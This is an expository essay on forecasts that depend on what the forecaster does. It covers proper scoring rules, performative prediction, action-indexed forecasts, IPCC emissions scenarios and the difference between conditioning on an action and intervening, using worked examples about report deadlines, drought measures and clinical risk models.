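# Forecasts That Depend on What the Forecaster Does

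## What a probability forecast usually takes for granted

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, as a number between 0 and 1 or as a percentage. Meteorologists publish such forecasts for rain and pollsters for elections, and most people make them about their own affairs without thinking of them as forecasts. The theory of how to state and score these numbers developed largely around the weather, which is a convenient subject because meteorologists can't influence it. But an economist's gloomy outlook can change what investors do, and someone who forecasts her own work also decides whether to do it. Economists and sociologists wrote about such cases through much of the twentieth century, and computer scientists have taken them up more recently.

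On a Monday, a meteorologist gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, and a writer gives a 65% chance that she will finish a report by Friday. The meteorologist's meaning is clear enough, even to someone who doubts her figure, but the writer's figure could mean at least two things. Suppose she thinks her chance is 90% if she clears the week for the report and 40% if she keeps giving it an hour a day. She may not have chosen yet, and may be averaging over the two courses with an even chance of each (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.65). Or she may have settled on a middle course, say three hours a day, and judged that this gives her a 65% chance. If she was averaging, her forecast will change to 90% or 40% as soon as she decides, without any news about the report itself. If she has already settled on three hours a day, her forecast should stay at 65% until something happens to the work.

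A colleague who hears only "65%" cannot know which of these she meant. Each course of action she could follow is a plan, and her number has no definite meaning until she names the plan it assumes or says that it averages over several. The meteorologist doesn't need to specify a plan, because the chance of rain tomorrow is the same whatever the meteorologist does.

### The basic terms

The probability a forecaster announces may differ from the one she believes. Her credence in a statement is her degree of belief in it, expressed as a probability. If she thinks an even-money bet on rain is fair, her credence in rain is 0.5. A meteorologist with that credence may announce 70%, perhaps because viewers are more forgiving when forecast rain doesn't come than when they get soaked unexpectedly.

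Calibration is a property of a long run of forecasts. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives the usual definition for events that either happen or do not, under which the event occurs in a fraction v of the cases where the forecast was v. If it rains on 30 of the 100 days for which a meteorologist announced a 30% chance of rain, her 30% forecasts are calibrated. Calibration is a fairly weak standard on its own. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who announces 30% every morning without checking the weather is also calibrated. The standard is even weaker when the forecaster controls the events. A writer who announces a 70% chance of finishing each of ten reports can make those forecasts calibrated by finishing seven and abandoning three.

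The conditional probability P(Y | A) is the probability of an event Y given the information that A is true. For example, the chance of rain may be 30% on an ordinary day but 80% given that everyone in the street is carrying an umbrella.

Intervention probability, written P(Y | do(A)), is the probability of Y if someone brings A about from outside. Handing an umbrella to everyone in the street leaves the chance of rain at 30%. Hardly anyone would confuse this with the conditional probability of rain given that people are carrying umbrellas, but the two are easier to confuse when the action is one's own. A writer who cancels her Thursday dinner gains an evening to work on her report, and she also learns something about how serious she is.

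### Why honest reporting pays

Nobody else can see a forecaster's credence, so a client who pays for a forecast has reason to wonder whether the number he hears is the one she believes. A scoring rule is a formula that pays a forecaster according to the forecast and what then happened. The survey *Forecasting* (2020) traces the idea to work by Brier in 1950 on evaluating weather forecasts. The rule that now carries his name, the Brier score, is minus the squared error:

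S(f, y) = −(f − y)²

Here f is the forecast, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 70% forecast of rain scores −0.09 if it rains and −0.49 if it stays dry. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is −1. Many texts drop the minus sign and treat the score as a penalty, which is equivalent.

Now let q be the forecaster's credence that it will rain, and suppose that q stays the same whatever she announces. Her expected score is

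−q(1 − f)² − (1 − q)f² = −(f − q)² − q(1 − q)

The last term does not contain f, so her forecast doesn't affect it. The term −(f − q)² is zero when f = q and negative otherwise, so she expects the best score when she announces exactly what she believes. With a credence of 0.7, she expects −0.21 if she is honest, −0.25 if she announces 50% or 90%, and −0.30 if she claims to be certain of rain.

A scoring rule is proper when announcing one's true credence maximises expected pay, and strictly proper when no other announcement does equally well. Some sensible-looking formulas are not proper. Suppose the client pays minus the absolute error rather than the squared error. The same forecaster, who believes 70%, then expects −0.7 + 0.4f from announcing f. This is highest at f = 1, so she should claim certainty.

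The algebra for the Brier score depends on holding the probability q fixed while the forecast f varies. This is safe for rain, because the forecast doesn't affect the weather. If announcing f changes q, then the term q(1 − q) changes too, and the forecaster may score better by announcing something other than what she believes.

The computer scientist John McCarthy stated this condition in 1956, in an early paper on scoring rules. McCarthy (1981) recalled the setting in a letter to the economist Martin Shubik. A client pays a weatherman according to the probabilities he assigned to different kinds of weather and the weather that occurred, and the first problem is to get the weatherman to give his actual subjective probabilities. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) quotes the fourth of McCarthy's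 assumptions, that neither the forecaster nor the person paying "can influence the predicted event", and adds that most later work on scoring rules assumes the same without mentioning it.

Under this assumption, the client can act on the forecast, but his action can't affect the event being forecast. In McCarthy's set-up, the client takes some action i, the weather turns out to be j, and he receives a payoff a(i, j) that depends on both. A farmer who hears "90% rain" can bring the harvest in early, which changes how much he loses if it rains but not whether it rains.

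McCarthy's letter then considers a problem of the kind just ruled out, though he does not present it that way. A business's outcome depends entirely on one contractor, and McCarthy conjectures that the only way to motivate the contractor fully is to sell him the business. The client now wants effort rather than the truth he wanted from the weatherman, and there is no obvious reason why one payment formula should secure both.

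The assumption can hold well enough over a short period and fail over a longer one. Boeken and colleagues mention a group of Covid-19 forecasters who kept to short horizons, reasoning that new public health measures would hardly affect the numbers so soon. Next week's cases mostly come from infections that have already happened. A forecast for three months ahead would have to account for how governments respond, possibly to the forecast itself.

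### Announcing and acting

McCarthy's assumption can fail because an announcement changes what other people do, or because the forecaster acts on the event directly.

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call predictions "performative" if they can influence their own outcome. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI system predicts whether a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers consult the prediction when they decide whether to withdraw their money. A high predicted probability leads more of them to withdraw, which makes a run more likely. A prediction can also make its outcome less likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in *Performative Prediction* that a traffic service that predicts an empty road will draw drivers onto it. Boeken and colleagues use the notation for interventions, writing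 P(Y | do(F)) for the distribution of the outcome Y when the forecaster issues the forecast F. This distribution depends on F in the bank example, but not when the forecast is about rain.

The audience may be a single person, including the person who pays the forecaster. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) gives the example of a hiring committee that estimates how likely each candidate is to accept an offer, then uses the estimates to help decide whom to make offers to and in what order. A candidate with a low estimate may then receive no offer, in which case she cannot accept and the committee never finds out whether its estimate was any good.

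The writer can raise or lower her chance of finishing the report by working or not working, whether or not anyone has heard her forecast. The same 2011 paper cites earlier research on experts who report a forecast and can then take action to alter the probabilities. Di, Dimitrov and He (2019), in *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets*, study two forecasters, Alice and Bob, in a prediction market, where people trade contracts whose value depends on a future event. Alice and Bob can each act to influence the event on which they are trading. In the notation above, P(Y | do(A)) now differs between the actions A open to the forecaster, even if P(Y | do(F)) is the same for every forecast F.

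Sealing the forecast in an envelope is a reasonable test for telling the two kinds of influence apart. If the newspaper locks its prediction in a safe, readers cannot respond to it, so it has no more effect on the outcome than a rain forecast has on the weather. The writer who seals her 65% in an envelope can still change the outcome by working through Thursday night or going to the cinema. The test is imperfect because someone who has written down "90%" may feel bound by it and work harder, so even a sealed forecast can influence the event through the forecaster. Some institutions also have both kinds of influence. A central bank that publishes an inflation forecast shifts what firms and workers expect, and it also sets the interest rate.

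The record of past forecasts may not reveal any of this. Perdomo observes that when a predictor shapes events to match its predictions, someone who looks only at the data could conclude that the predictor has no influence and is simply very good at predicting.

What counts as an honest forecast also becomes less obvious. A rain forecaster has one credence and either announces it or does not. If the announcement will change the probability, she may have one credence before she speaks and another afterwards. Oesterheld and colleagues use the later one, so a prediction is honest if it equals what the expert believes given that she has made it. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) counts any forecast that differs from the true probability as manipulation, but concedes in its conclusion that the reality can be murkier. The writer has the further difficulty that her credence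 depends on what she intends to do this week, which she may not have decided.

Scholars have studied influence through announcements for longer. In a 1928 thesis, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast published with enough authority would change economic activity and so make itself wrong. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton named the opposite case, the self-fulfilling prophecy, in 1948. In his definition, quoted in the handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a false view of a situation prompts new behaviour that makes the view come true. His example was an invented bank that was sound in 1932 until a rumour of insolvency led depositors to withdraw their money. The encyclopedia article *Self-fulfilling prophecy* reports his contrast with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. Merton's definition is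 narrower than the modern idea of a performative forecast because it requires the belief to be false at the start. A forecast that raises the chance of a bank run from 30% to 40% is performative even if nobody ever held a false belief.

Two papers published in 1954 addressed whether a public forecast can be accurate once people react to it. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices. Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which can draw some voters to the predicted winner and others to the underdog. All three concluded that, under fairly mild conditions, at least one forecast would still come true after being published. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which cannot change events, from public ones, which can. The writer's sealed envelope doesn't fit neatly into either category, because her prediction is private and changes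 nothing by itself, yet whether it comes true is still largely up to her.

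## Giving a separate probability for each plan

The writer with the ambiguous 65% forecast could have given her colleague a separate probability for each plan she was considering. An action-indexed forecast is a set of probabilities for one event, one for each plan someone could follow. Boeken and colleagues define a "conditional forecast" almost identically, as a set of forecasts F(Y | A = a), one for each action a.

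Lydia Nottingham argues in a short Substack post that forecasts need this kind of index to be coherent. She labels the post as scratchpad notes that she doesn't plan to continue, and a line at the top now points to a replacement, "Deep Anti-Determinism", so the notes may not be her settled view. But they contain a definition precise enough to test on an example.

### Improving the plan and the forecast together

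Nottingham starts with someone who wants an event E to happen. Her present plan is π₀, and she estimates P(E | π₀), the chance of E if she follows it. Because this is below 1, she looks for a better plan, π₁, and estimates P(E | π₁). If that doesn't satisfy her, she looks for π₂, and so on, making a new forecast each time she changes the plan.

If every plan improves on the one before, the estimates keep rising but can't pass 1, so by the monotone convergence theorem they approach a limit. This limit is their supremum, the smallest number that none of them exceeds. Nottingham then defines a probability forecast as the supremum of these estimates over the plans that the forecaster is willing to follow to push the forecast in her preferred direction. A forecaster who wants E not to happen would run the same procedure downwards and finish with the lowest probability she could reach.

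Nottingham assumes that people eventually run out of ideas or time and stop at a plan whose chance of success is still below 1. In a version she considers more realistic, the person thinks up several plans at once and chooses the best one her resources allow. Searching also uses resources, so a person who has resources u and spends a fraction x of them looking for a plan has to choose among the plans she can carry out with the remaining (1 − x)u. For example, if a manager has ten weeks to get a report published and spends nine of them finding the best editor in the country, the editor has only one week to edit it.

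### One report and four forecasts

Suppose this manager is responsible for a report by several contributors, and one of the chapters is hers. A colleague asks her how likely the report is to come out by 30 June. Publication by then is worth 100 to her, in the same units as her costs.

| Plan | Chance of publication by 30 June | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as now | 0.40 | 0 | 40 |
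| Hire an editor | 0.70 | 20 | 50 |
| Suspend all other work | 0.85 | 60 | 25 |
| Withhold her own chapter | 0.05 | 0 | 5 |

The net value is 100 times the chance, minus the cost. The four rows make up her action-indexed forecast, and she could give her colleague the first two columns. If he insists on one number, the right one depends on what he wants to know.

He may want to know what will happen if she carries on as she is, perhaps because he is wondering whether to step in. That is the current-plan forecast, 0.40. If he assumes that she will choose the plan that serves her best, he wants the best-choice forecast, 0.70, because hiring an editor has the highest net value. She could raise the chance to at most 0.85 if she cared only about the deadline. That maximum may interest someone thinking of offering her more money, but she does not intend to pay 60 for it.

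An observer who doesn't know what she will do needs a different number again. Suppose he gives the first three plans probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and is sure that she won't withhold her chapter. His overall forecast is

0.6 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.535

This is the figure he should use if he wants to bet on the date. It isn't the chance of publication under any plan she could follow, and it will change as soon as he sees an editor arrive. (Whether the manager could work out an overall forecast for herself, by putting probabilities on her own plans, is a disputed question in decision theory.)

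The best-choice forecast depends on what the manager wants as well as what she believes. If timely publication were worth less than about 67 to her, the editor would not justify the cost and she would forecast 0.40. If it were worth more than about 267, she would suspend her other work and forecast 0.85. If she would rather the report never appeared, she would withhold her chapter and forecast 0.05. Managers who agree on every probability in the table can therefore give very different forecasts, all of them correct. If a manager's forecast rises from 0.40 to 0.70, her colleagues can't tell whether she has learned something about the report or just decided that it matters more.

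Nottingham's definition is ambiguous here because "willing" has two possible meanings. If it covers any plan the manager would follow if she had to, including suspending her other work, the supremum is 0.85. If it covers only the plan she would actually choose after weighing the drawbacks, the answer is 0.70, but there is usually only one such plan, so the supremum is redundant. The narrower meaning is still better for anybody relying on the forecast. A printer who books his presses based on the 0.85 figure expects to be let down 15% of the time, but under the plan the manager actually follows, it will happen 30% of the time.

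### Objections to the argument

Nottingham is therefore sceptical of most forecasting. She argues that anyone who models an event well enough to predict it confidently should also understand it well enough to change it. A commenter on the post replies that they can confidently predict the sun will rise tomorrow, and asks whether that means they can stop it.

The sunrise refutes the general claim but not the definition. P(E | π) is the same for every plan π that anyone could follow, so the supremum over plans is just the ordinary forecast. The inference from predicting to controlling can fail in two places. First, someone may predict well without understanding. In *The Unholy Methods of Soothsayers*, a post from his graduate seminar on forecasting, Recht (2026) argues that successful prediction doesn't imply understanding, and says that one can prove this mathematically. He discusses defensive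 forecasting, which picks each new forecast by a mechanical rule. Second, someone may understand an event without being able to control it. An astronomer knows what would have to change for the sun not to rise, but she can't stop the Earth's rotation. A pollster may be quite sure that turnout among young voters will decide an election, but be able to get only a few of them to the polls.

Nottingham's own notation can handle the pollster, since it includes only the plans that a person's resources allow, and none of his would noticeably change the election. She more or less concedes this when she asks forecasters to say how much their actions would change the outcome. Her scepticism therefore applies mainly where the probabilities in the table differ widely between plans, as they do for the manager, whose plans range from 0.05 to 0.85. It has little bearing on wars, elections or exchange rates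 as most people forecast them.

A forecaster can also have control over an outcome without understanding it well, particularly the power to prevent it. The manager may have only a vague idea of why reports come out late, but she can still make this one late by not handing in her chapter.

Another comment on the post points out that a sequence of plans can improve forever and still converge to less than 1. If there is a one-in-five chance of a strike at the printer's that the manager can't influence, her successive plans might give 0.40, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.75, halving the distance to 0.80 each time. The comment quotes Nottingham as writing that the supremum equals 1. The post no longer contains that equation, though Nottingham still mentions "an intuition going around" that the supremum is 1 when every available plan counts.

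The theorem also guarantees convergence only to the supremum of the plans that the manager thought of, which may be well below the best plan open to her. She could improve her arrangements with the printer until the chance was close to 0.80 and never consider publishing online, where a strike wouldn't matter.

Errors in the estimates are a further problem, and Nottingham doesn't discuss them. The manager can only compare her estimates of the plans' chances, and the plan with the highest estimate tends to be one she has overestimated. Suppose that five plans all have a true chance of 0.50 and that her estimates scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest of the five estimates will average about 0.62. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, and it gets worse as the number of plans grows. Some of the rise in a long sequence of improving forecasts may therefore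 come from error. Nottingham says that of two people with equal resources who both want E, the smarter will have a plan at least as likely to succeed. Even if that is right, the less careful of the two may well announce the higher probability.

Plans for different events also compete for the same resources. Nottingham notes that people usually care about many events at once, but for simplicity she assumes that the agent puts all its effort into one. Suppose instead that the manager has two reports due on 30 June. If she splits her time, each has a chance of 0.40. If she puts all her time into one, its chance rises to 0.85 and the other's falls to 0.10. The ceiling for each report is 0.85, so anyone who reads both ceilings as forecasts will expect 1.7 reports on average. The manager can't achieve that under any plan. She can expect 0.8 reports if she splits her time and 0.95 if she doesn't.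 Forecasts that people will use together should all assume the same plan, which is easy to forget when the person responsible for each project supplies its forecast.

### Whose plans belong in the index

The table lists only the manager's plans, but other people also affect whether the report comes out. Her figure of 0.70 with an editor already averages over what they might do. Perhaps she thinks there is a 75% chance that the other contributors deliver on time, and that publication then has a chance of 0.80, against 0.40 if they are late (0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.70). In general, if σ stands for what the others do,

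P(E | π) = Σ P(σ | π) × P(E | π, σ)

where the sum runs over all the possible σ. A forecaster can move anyone's plans from the average into the index by listing them separately. The contributors themselves would probably rather hear 0.80 and 0.40 than 0.70, because the difference between those two figures is up to them.

A table covering every combination of everyone's plans would be useless. Ten people with three options each would need 59,049 rows. The probabilities would also be closer to 0 or 1, because little is uncertain once everyone's conduct is fixed, and all the uncertainty would instead be about which row applies.

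There is particular reason to give a separate probability for each of the audience's plans when the audience will react to the forecast. Suppose the manager's director pays for an editor whenever he hears a figure below 0.50. If she tells him only "0.40", he pays, and the chance becomes 0.70. If she tells him that the chance is 0.40 without an editor and 0.70 with one, both figures stay correct whatever he decides. Boeken and colleagues show that this works in general if the forecast affects the outcome only through the audience's action and no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. Under those conditions, the probability given each action doesn't depend on the forecast.

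A workable rule is to list the plans of the people who will use the forecast to make a choice, and to average over everyone else's plans. A forecaster may then need different tables for different readers. The director can decide how to use the money, and the contributors can decide how to use their evenings. A bookseller waiting for the report controls nothing relevant and needs only the overall forecast.

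### Climate scenarios

Climate scientists have published forecasts of this kind for decades, though theirs depend on what nearly everyone alive does. Warming this century depends partly on how the atmosphere responds to greenhouse gases and partly on how much people emit. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, handles emissions through scenarios, each describing one possible course for the century. The IPCC says in its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* that scenarios help with systems that are inherently unpredictable or scientifically very uncertain.

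That report came out in 2000 with 40 scenarios. *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) describes how the IPCC's team produced them from six computer models and a wide range of assumptions about what drives emissions. The team held that nobody could assign a likelihood to any of the scenarios, and that the full range was the best description of the uncertainty. In the manager's example, this would mean listing the rows of the table without saying how likely each one was.

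A scenario is broader than a plan because it may include population and economic growth, which no government can simply select. But some pairs of scenarios come close to isolating a choice. In testimony to a United States Senate committee, the climatologist Stephen Schneider (2003) compared a fossil-fuel-intensive scenario called A1FI with one called A1T, in which clean technology spreads quickly. The two share their other main assumptions, so he could treat the difference between them as a "policy lever".

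Schneider's testimony shows how to build an action-indexed forecast of warming. Climate sensitivity is the warming that eventually follows from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Schneider took three values for it from an earlier statistical estimate: 1.1°C, with a 10% chance that the truth was lower, 2.0°C as the midpoint, and 6.8°C, with a 10% chance that it was higher. He ran each value through both scenarios to see when warming would pass 3.5°C, his cautious threshold for danger. Warming passed the threshold before 2100 with the middle and high values under A1FI, but only with the high value under A1T. The chance of passing it by 2100 was therefore at least 50% under A1FI and between 10% and 50% under A1T.

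Schneider pointed out that his six curves carried no probabilities for the scenarios themselves, so they didn't give an overall chance of dangerous warming. He thought researchers should supply those probabilities next. If, for example, two analysts agreed that the chance was 60% under A1FI and 20% under A1T, they could still disagree about which scenario people would follow. One who gave the two scenarios equal weight would report an overall chance of 40%, while one who gave A1FI a weight of a tenth and A1T the rest would report 24%.

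### The dispute over probabilities for scenarios

Researchers had disagreed openly since 2001 about whether to supply those weights. Schneider (2001), in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, argued in *Nature* that combating global warming required first assessing how likely it was. Two months later in the same journal, Grübler and Nakicenovic (2001), who had both worked on the scenarios, argued in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not guess which was most likely.

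The IPCC (2007) later summarised both positions. Supporters of probabilities argued that if experts didn't assign them, decision-makers would assign their own, without the techniques that help to control well-known biases. Opponents argued that the subject involved deep uncertainty, so experts' probabilities might misrepresent what anyone knew. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues say deep uncertainty exists when decision-makers don't know or can't agree on the model of the system, the probabilities to feed into it, or the values by which to rank the options.

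The supporters were right that some readers need weights. A coastal town deciding how high to build a sea wall has almost no effect on global emissions. It has to plan for some future sea level, and if it counts all 40 scenarios equally it has still weighted them, probably badly. The opponents' position makes more sense for a large government deciding on its emissions. A probability for A1FI is partly a probability that such governments will fail to act, and their ministers need to know what would follow from each policy, which the separate entries already show. The town should put its own wall heights in the index and average over the world's emissions, and the government should put emissions policies in the index. The complaint about deep uncertainty remains, because even the town may have no trustworthy weights to average with.

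Lempert and colleagues proposed a method that needs fewer probabilities. In the standard method, which they call "predict-then-act", analysts agree on probabilities for the possible states of the world and then rank policies by expected value. In the alternative, analysts start with the available policies and look for the conditions under which each would do badly. Both methods might use the same thousands of computer runs with randomly chosen inputs. An analyst using the standard method would report a probability distribution, perhaps for the temperature in 2100. An analyst using the alternative would take one strategy, find the runs in which it did badly, and describe what those runs had in common, so that decision-makers could look for a cheap hedge against those conditions.

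Probabilities then come in late, and only a few are needed, often as thresholds. Lempert and colleagues reproduce an analysis of how likely drastic climate damage would have to be to justify switching from the proposed strategy to another. The manager could find a similar threshold for her report. If she trusts her figure of 0.40 for carrying on as now, hiring the editor is better whenever it raises the chance above 0.60, since 100 × 0.60 − 20 = 40. She doesn't have to decide whether the true figure is 0.65 or 0.75, and she doesn't need the observer's 0.535 to make this choice.

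Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that analysts using this method still have to choose the models, the ranges of inputs and the strategies worth considering, and that their sense of what is politically possible can shape those choices. They think the standard method takes fewer resources and is probably more useful where science can define a problem tightly.

### "Business as usual" and current practice

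People still treat one scenario as the expected future when forecasters refuse to give scenarios probabilities. The phrase "business as usual" encourages this. It sounds like a current-plan forecast, but readers easily take it to mean what is most likely to happen, and authors have applied it to scenarios near the top of the range. In 2009, Schneider's *The worst-case scenario* used it for the high-emission A1FI scenario, although the scenarios' developers had called all of them equally sound.

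The climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected to this habit in a 2020 comment in *Nature*. They focused on RCP8.5, a later high-emission scenario that many studies had presented as business as usual. They argued that its developers had meant it to explore an unlikely, high-risk future, and that reaching it would generally require a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century. Under policies already in place, warming was projected to reach roughly 3°C, well short of what RCP8.5 implied. They asked researchers to label such scenarios as unlikely worst cases and to include more plausible ones alongside them.

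The mistake in the studies they criticised was like labelling an entry at the edge of the manager's table as the current plan. This mistake matters most when someone estimates the benefit of a policy, because a baseline that is too high makes any policy appear to prevent more warming than it would. Correcting it requires only an accurate account of the policies now in force, not a full set of probabilities. But governments may not keep to those policies, so a current-policy forecast of 3°C isn't an overall forecast either.

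The IPCC's 2021 assessment of the physical science, which Boeken and colleagues use as an example of a conditional forecast, gave separate projections for five main scenarios. For 2081–2100, it put warming since the late nineteenth century at 1.0 to 1.8°C in the lowest scenario, 2.1 to 3.5°C in the middle one and 3.3 to 5.7°C in the highest. The IPCC called each range "very likely", which it defines as a probability of at least 90%. It gave no numerical probabilities for the scenarios themselves, but described the likelihood of the highest ones as low because of recent developments in the energy sector. This combination of numerical probabilities within scenarios and occasional verbal judgements about them is a compromise between the positions of 2001.

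Some IPCC results are conditional on something closer to a plan, a carbon dioxide concentration that governments could adopt as a target. The IPCC (2007) reports a study of many variants of one climate model, in which 5% of the variants passed an assumed threshold for the loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet when the concentration settled near 450 parts per million. Such a figure is more useful to a minister than a storyline about the world economy, though it doesn't measure how likely governments are to meet the target.

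The world will follow only one course of emissions, so most entries in any such table will never be tested directly. Boeken and colleagues call a conditional forecast observationally correct if it gives the right probability for every action that has some chance of occurring once the forecast is out, and counterfactually correct if it is also right about the actions that have no chance. For the observer who is certain that the manager won't withhold her chapter, 0.05 is a probability for an action with no chance of occurring, so no one would find out if he had written 0.5 instead.

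Climate modellers can at least test the model behind the entries. Schneider told the senators that after Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, several modelling groups correctly forecast that the planet would cool by several tenths of a degree. The seasons provide another test, though he warned that a model can reproduce them and still be wrong about changes over decades. The manager has no similar way to test her figures. If she follows her best plan, she will find out whether one report with an editor came out on time, but she won't be able to check her figure for carrying on without an editor.

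## Learning that an action was taken versus taking it

The manager could try to check her figures against other people's reports. Suppose her organisation's records show that 45% of reports with a hired editor came out on time, against 60% of those without one. The figures in her table, where an editor raises the chance from 0.40 to 0.70, could still be right. Managers mostly hire editors for reports that are already in trouble, so the records could hide a real benefit.

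The 45% figure estimates the conditional probability P(Y | A), which is a sensible forecast for someone who knows only that a report has an editor. The manager needs the intervention probability P(Y | do(A)), the chance that her report will be published on time if she hires an editor. The two probabilities differ because trouble with the draft makes managers more likely to hire an editor and also makes the report more likely to be late. Statisticians call such a common cause a confounder.

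### An emergency measure that looks harmful

In an invented farming region, each county has either a severe or a mild drought every year, with equal probability. Officials can adopt an emergency measure, such as buying extra water for irrigation. They adopt it in 80% of severe years and 10% of mild ones. It cuts the chance of heavy crop losses from 0.60 to 0.40 in a severe year and from 0.10 to 0.05 in a mild one, so it helps in both. In 2,000 yearly county records, the expected counts are:

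| Drought | Measure | Records | Heavy losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Adopted | 800 | 320 |
| Severe | Not adopted | 200 | 120 |
| Mild | Adopted | 100 | 5 |
| Mild | Not adopted | 900 | 90 |

An analyst who ignores the first column finds heavy losses in 325 of the 900 records with the measure (0.361) and in 210 of the 1,100 without it (0.191). The measure appears to nearly double the risk.

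If every county adopts the measure, however severe the drought, the 1,000 severe years bring 400 heavy losses and the 1,000 mild years bring 50. That is 450 in 2,000, an intervention probability of 0.225. If no county adopts it, there are 600 + 100 = 700 heavy losses, a probability of 0.35. The measure therefore prevents more than a third of the heavy losses that would occur without it.

With s standing for the severity of the drought, the two calculations are

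P(Y | A) = Σ P(s | A) × P(Y | A, s)

P(Y | do(A)) = Σ P(s) × P(Y | A, s)

Both calculations use the same chances of loss within each kind of year but weight the years differently. Of the 900 records with the measure, 800 come from severe years, so conditioning gives severe years a weight of 0.889 (0.889 × 0.40 + 0.111 × 0.05 = 0.361). Intervening leaves their weight at 0.5, because buying water doesn't make a drought more severe (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.225).

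An insurer who hears that a county has adopted the measure, and knows nothing else about its year, should still expect heavy losses with probability 0.361. But an official who uses that figure to decide whether to adopt the measure will make a mistake. Anyone reading an action-indexed forecast therefore needs to know whether its probabilities are for learning that an action was taken or for taking it. The same applies to markets that price each option separately.

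Conditioning on an action and intervening to take it give the same result for an official who already knows how severe the drought is. In a severe year she compares 0.40 with 0.60 either way, because severity is the only confounder in the example. The danger of confusing the two is greatest for an analyst who knows less than the people whose decisions produced the records.

### Whether anyone can score such a forecast

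Some forecasters doubt that an intervention probability is a forecast at all. Researchers might ask forecasters how likely a catastrophe is by 2100 if governments adopt a certain policy by 2030. Those who think governments would adopt it only after a frightening accident will give a higher probability of catastrophe with the policy than without it, even if they think the policy would help. Their answers then can't show whether the policy is a good idea. The researchers could ask them to hold all else equal, but the doubters object that nobody could score the answer against an outcome, because a world where only the policy changes will never come about.

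Asking more conditional questions doesn't necessarily separate the effects of an action from what we learn when someone takes it. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* (Hickman, 2025) ranks questions by mutual information, a measure of how much the answer to one reveals about the answer to another. This is a good way to find out what an expert's forecast depends on. But a question about whether everyone in the street is carrying an umbrella would rank highly for predicting rain, even though umbrellas don't cause rain. Mutual information is also never negative, so it can't show whether a policy helps or harms.

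An intervention removes only the link between a measure and the usual reasons for adopting it. Officials can break that link in practice by tossing a coin to decide whether to adopt the measure. The measure can still change other things, so "holding all else equal" is a misleading description. If a county buys water, its farmers may plant more and its taxes may rise, and P(Y | do(A)) includes the effects of both on crop losses.

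Randomised trials work this way. If a coin flip decides whether each of the 2,000 counties adopts the measure, severe and mild droughts will be about equally common among those that adopt it and those that don't. Heavy losses will follow in about 22.5% of the first group and 35% of the second. The conditional probabilities in the trial equal the intervention probabilities, so the ordinary Brier score applies. A forecaster who announced 0.361 for the counties with the measure would score about 0.019 worse per county, on average, than one who announced 0.225. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* describes how to get more specific forecasts from a trial by fitting one prediction model to the treated group and another to the control group.

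A trial yields only average effects for groups of similar counties, not the effect on any one county. *From algorithms to action* notes that single medical trials are usually too small to take many patient characteristics into account. A trial also replaces the normal way of making the decision. A measure may work better when farmers campaigned for it than when a coin toss imposed it, and in that case the trial doesn't quite estimate the effect that officials need to know.

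The objection does hold for one-off events. Nobody can randomise a world treaty, so an intervention probability for 2100 may never be scored. But the same is true of an ordinary conditional forecast if governments never adopt the treaty.

### Adjusting for confounders without a trial

Without a trial, analysts can try to correct for the confounding in existing records. If the records include the severity of each drought, the formula for P(Y | do(A)) gives the right answer directly. Inverse probability weighting instead counts each record more heavily the less likely its county was to act as it did. Counties had an 80% chance of taking the measure in severe years and a 10% chance in mild ones, so each severe record with the measure counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times and each mild one counts 1/0.1 = 10 times. The weighted losses are 320 × 1.25 + 5 × 10 = 450. Dividing by the weighted total of 2,000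 records gives 0.225 again.

*Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) lists three assumptions behind such methods. Exchangeability requires the analyst to have measured and corrected for enough of the factors that affect both the action and the outcome. Positivity requires some cases with the action and some without it for every relevant combination of circumstances. If officials had adopted the measure in every severe year, no record could show what happens in a severe year without it. Consistency requires the outcomes in the imagined scenario to match those in the real one for people who act the same way. This assumption fails if, for example, farmers who know no help is coming plant different crops.

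Adjusting for partial information about a confounder may still give the wrong direction of effect. Suppose the counties' records of severity are correct 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to anything else. An analyst who adjusts for recorded severity gets about 0.34 with the measure and 0.23 without it. These estimates are closer to the truth than 0.36 and 0.19, but the measure still looks harmful.

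Adjusting for more variables can also make an estimate of an action's effect worse. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model of Covid-19 deaths, built from the records of more than 17 million adults in the United Kingdom, in which current smokers appeared to be at lower risk. The model also adjusted for respiratory diseases, which smoking can cause, so it compared smokers and non-smokers with the same lung health and left out some of the harm that smoking does. The model's developers had warned against reading the figures causally, but policy-makers at first read them that way, and France almost left smokers out of its shielding policies.

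### Prediction under interventions in medicine

Doctors often have to forecast what a patient's risk would be if she followed a particular course of treatment. Medical statisticians call this "prediction under interventions", and most clinical prediction models don't do it. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues give the example of PREDICT, a New Zealand model of cardiovascular disease. For one woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure drugs, it gives a five-year risk of 11%. Changing the entry for the drugs to "no" lowers the figure to 8%. She shouldn't stop taking them on this basis. The most likely explanation is that past high blood pressure, which the model leaves out, led doctors to prescribe the drugs and also raised patients' risk.

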